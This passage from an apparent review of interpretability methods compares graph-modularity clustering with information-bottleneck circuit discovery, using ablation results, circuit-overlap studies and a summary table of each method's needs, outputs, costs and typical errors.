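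In the iris network, only three of the five neurons in the last hidden layer were important for passing on information, because the other two had ReLU outputs of zero. The researchers could also remove weights that carried little information without losing much accuracy. But they used mutual information only to measure connection strength. They didn't choose a second set of units that preserved the output, so the experiment can't show whether the communities match circuits.

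In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) used ablation to test whether graph clusters affect a model's output. Xu linked attention heads that tended to focus sharply on the same inputs, chose one cluster per test, and compared ablating it with ablating five random sets of heads of the same size. In two models with about a billion parameters each, ablating the cluster had a larger effect than ablating random heads on at least one measure. In a third model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, ablating the cluster improved the predictions.

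The clearest cluster in the study had five heads in the first layer of the model OLMo 1B. Ablating them raised the model's loss by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for random heads from that layer. However, the intact model predicted the right token on only 1% of the examples used, so this is weak evidence that the heads perform a useful job. Xu formed the clusters from the heads' activity alone, but used earlier labels for the heads' functions to choose the number of clusters and the cluster to test.

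Even a direct comparison would be hard to interpret, because neither method gives a single answer for a given network. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) compares pairs of circuits that perform the same task in a language model. Across six tasks, the two circuits in a pair shared only 4% to 6% of the edges found in either. They shared 49% to 67% of the nodes, but each circuit contained more than half of all the nodes, so a large overlap was likely anyway. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different kinds of ablation can produce different circuits from the same model and task. A poor match between a cluster and one circuit might therefore mean only that another circuit would have matched better.

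Clusters also vary with the resolution of the search. Shilov and colleagues searched Llama for groups of neurons at 14 resolutions. The best single resolution was 256, but the best pair was 128 and 512, which explained 8.1% of prompts. A network's layers can also cause errors in the search. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports that the standard Louvain algorithm wrongly split modules in networks trained by trial and error to choose actions, while a version adapted to layered networks recovered them.

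The two-image network would be a good place to start a direct comparison, because its expected halves are known. Researchers could cluster its weights, train one set of gates for each digit and another for the sum, and measure how much the clusters overlap with the groups the gates select. They would need to repeat both searches from several random starts to see how much each method's results vary. They would also need to compare the overlap with that of random groups of the same size in the same layers.

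The table compares the usual forms of the two methods.

| | Graph modularity | Information bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Weights, or activations or attributions on a set of inputs | A trained network, inputs for a task and a relevance variable |
| What it returns | Groups without labels, and a score for the division | A ranking of parts by how much signal they must pass, which a cut-off turns into a circuit |
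| Must the researcher name a task? | No, but the choice of inputs matters if the edges depend on activity | Yes |
| Does it give a partition? | Usually, with each unit in one group | No; circuits can share units, and some units may belong to none |
| Cost | One clustering, plus one for each shuffled copy (usually 50 for Filan and colleagues); attribution graphs can need millions of prompts | A new training run for each task; Bian and colleagues used 1,300 epochs for heads and 3,000 for edges |
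| Typical error | Treating a densely connected group as a part with its own job | Treating one sufficient circuit as the only one, or missing separate jobs that contribute to the same output |
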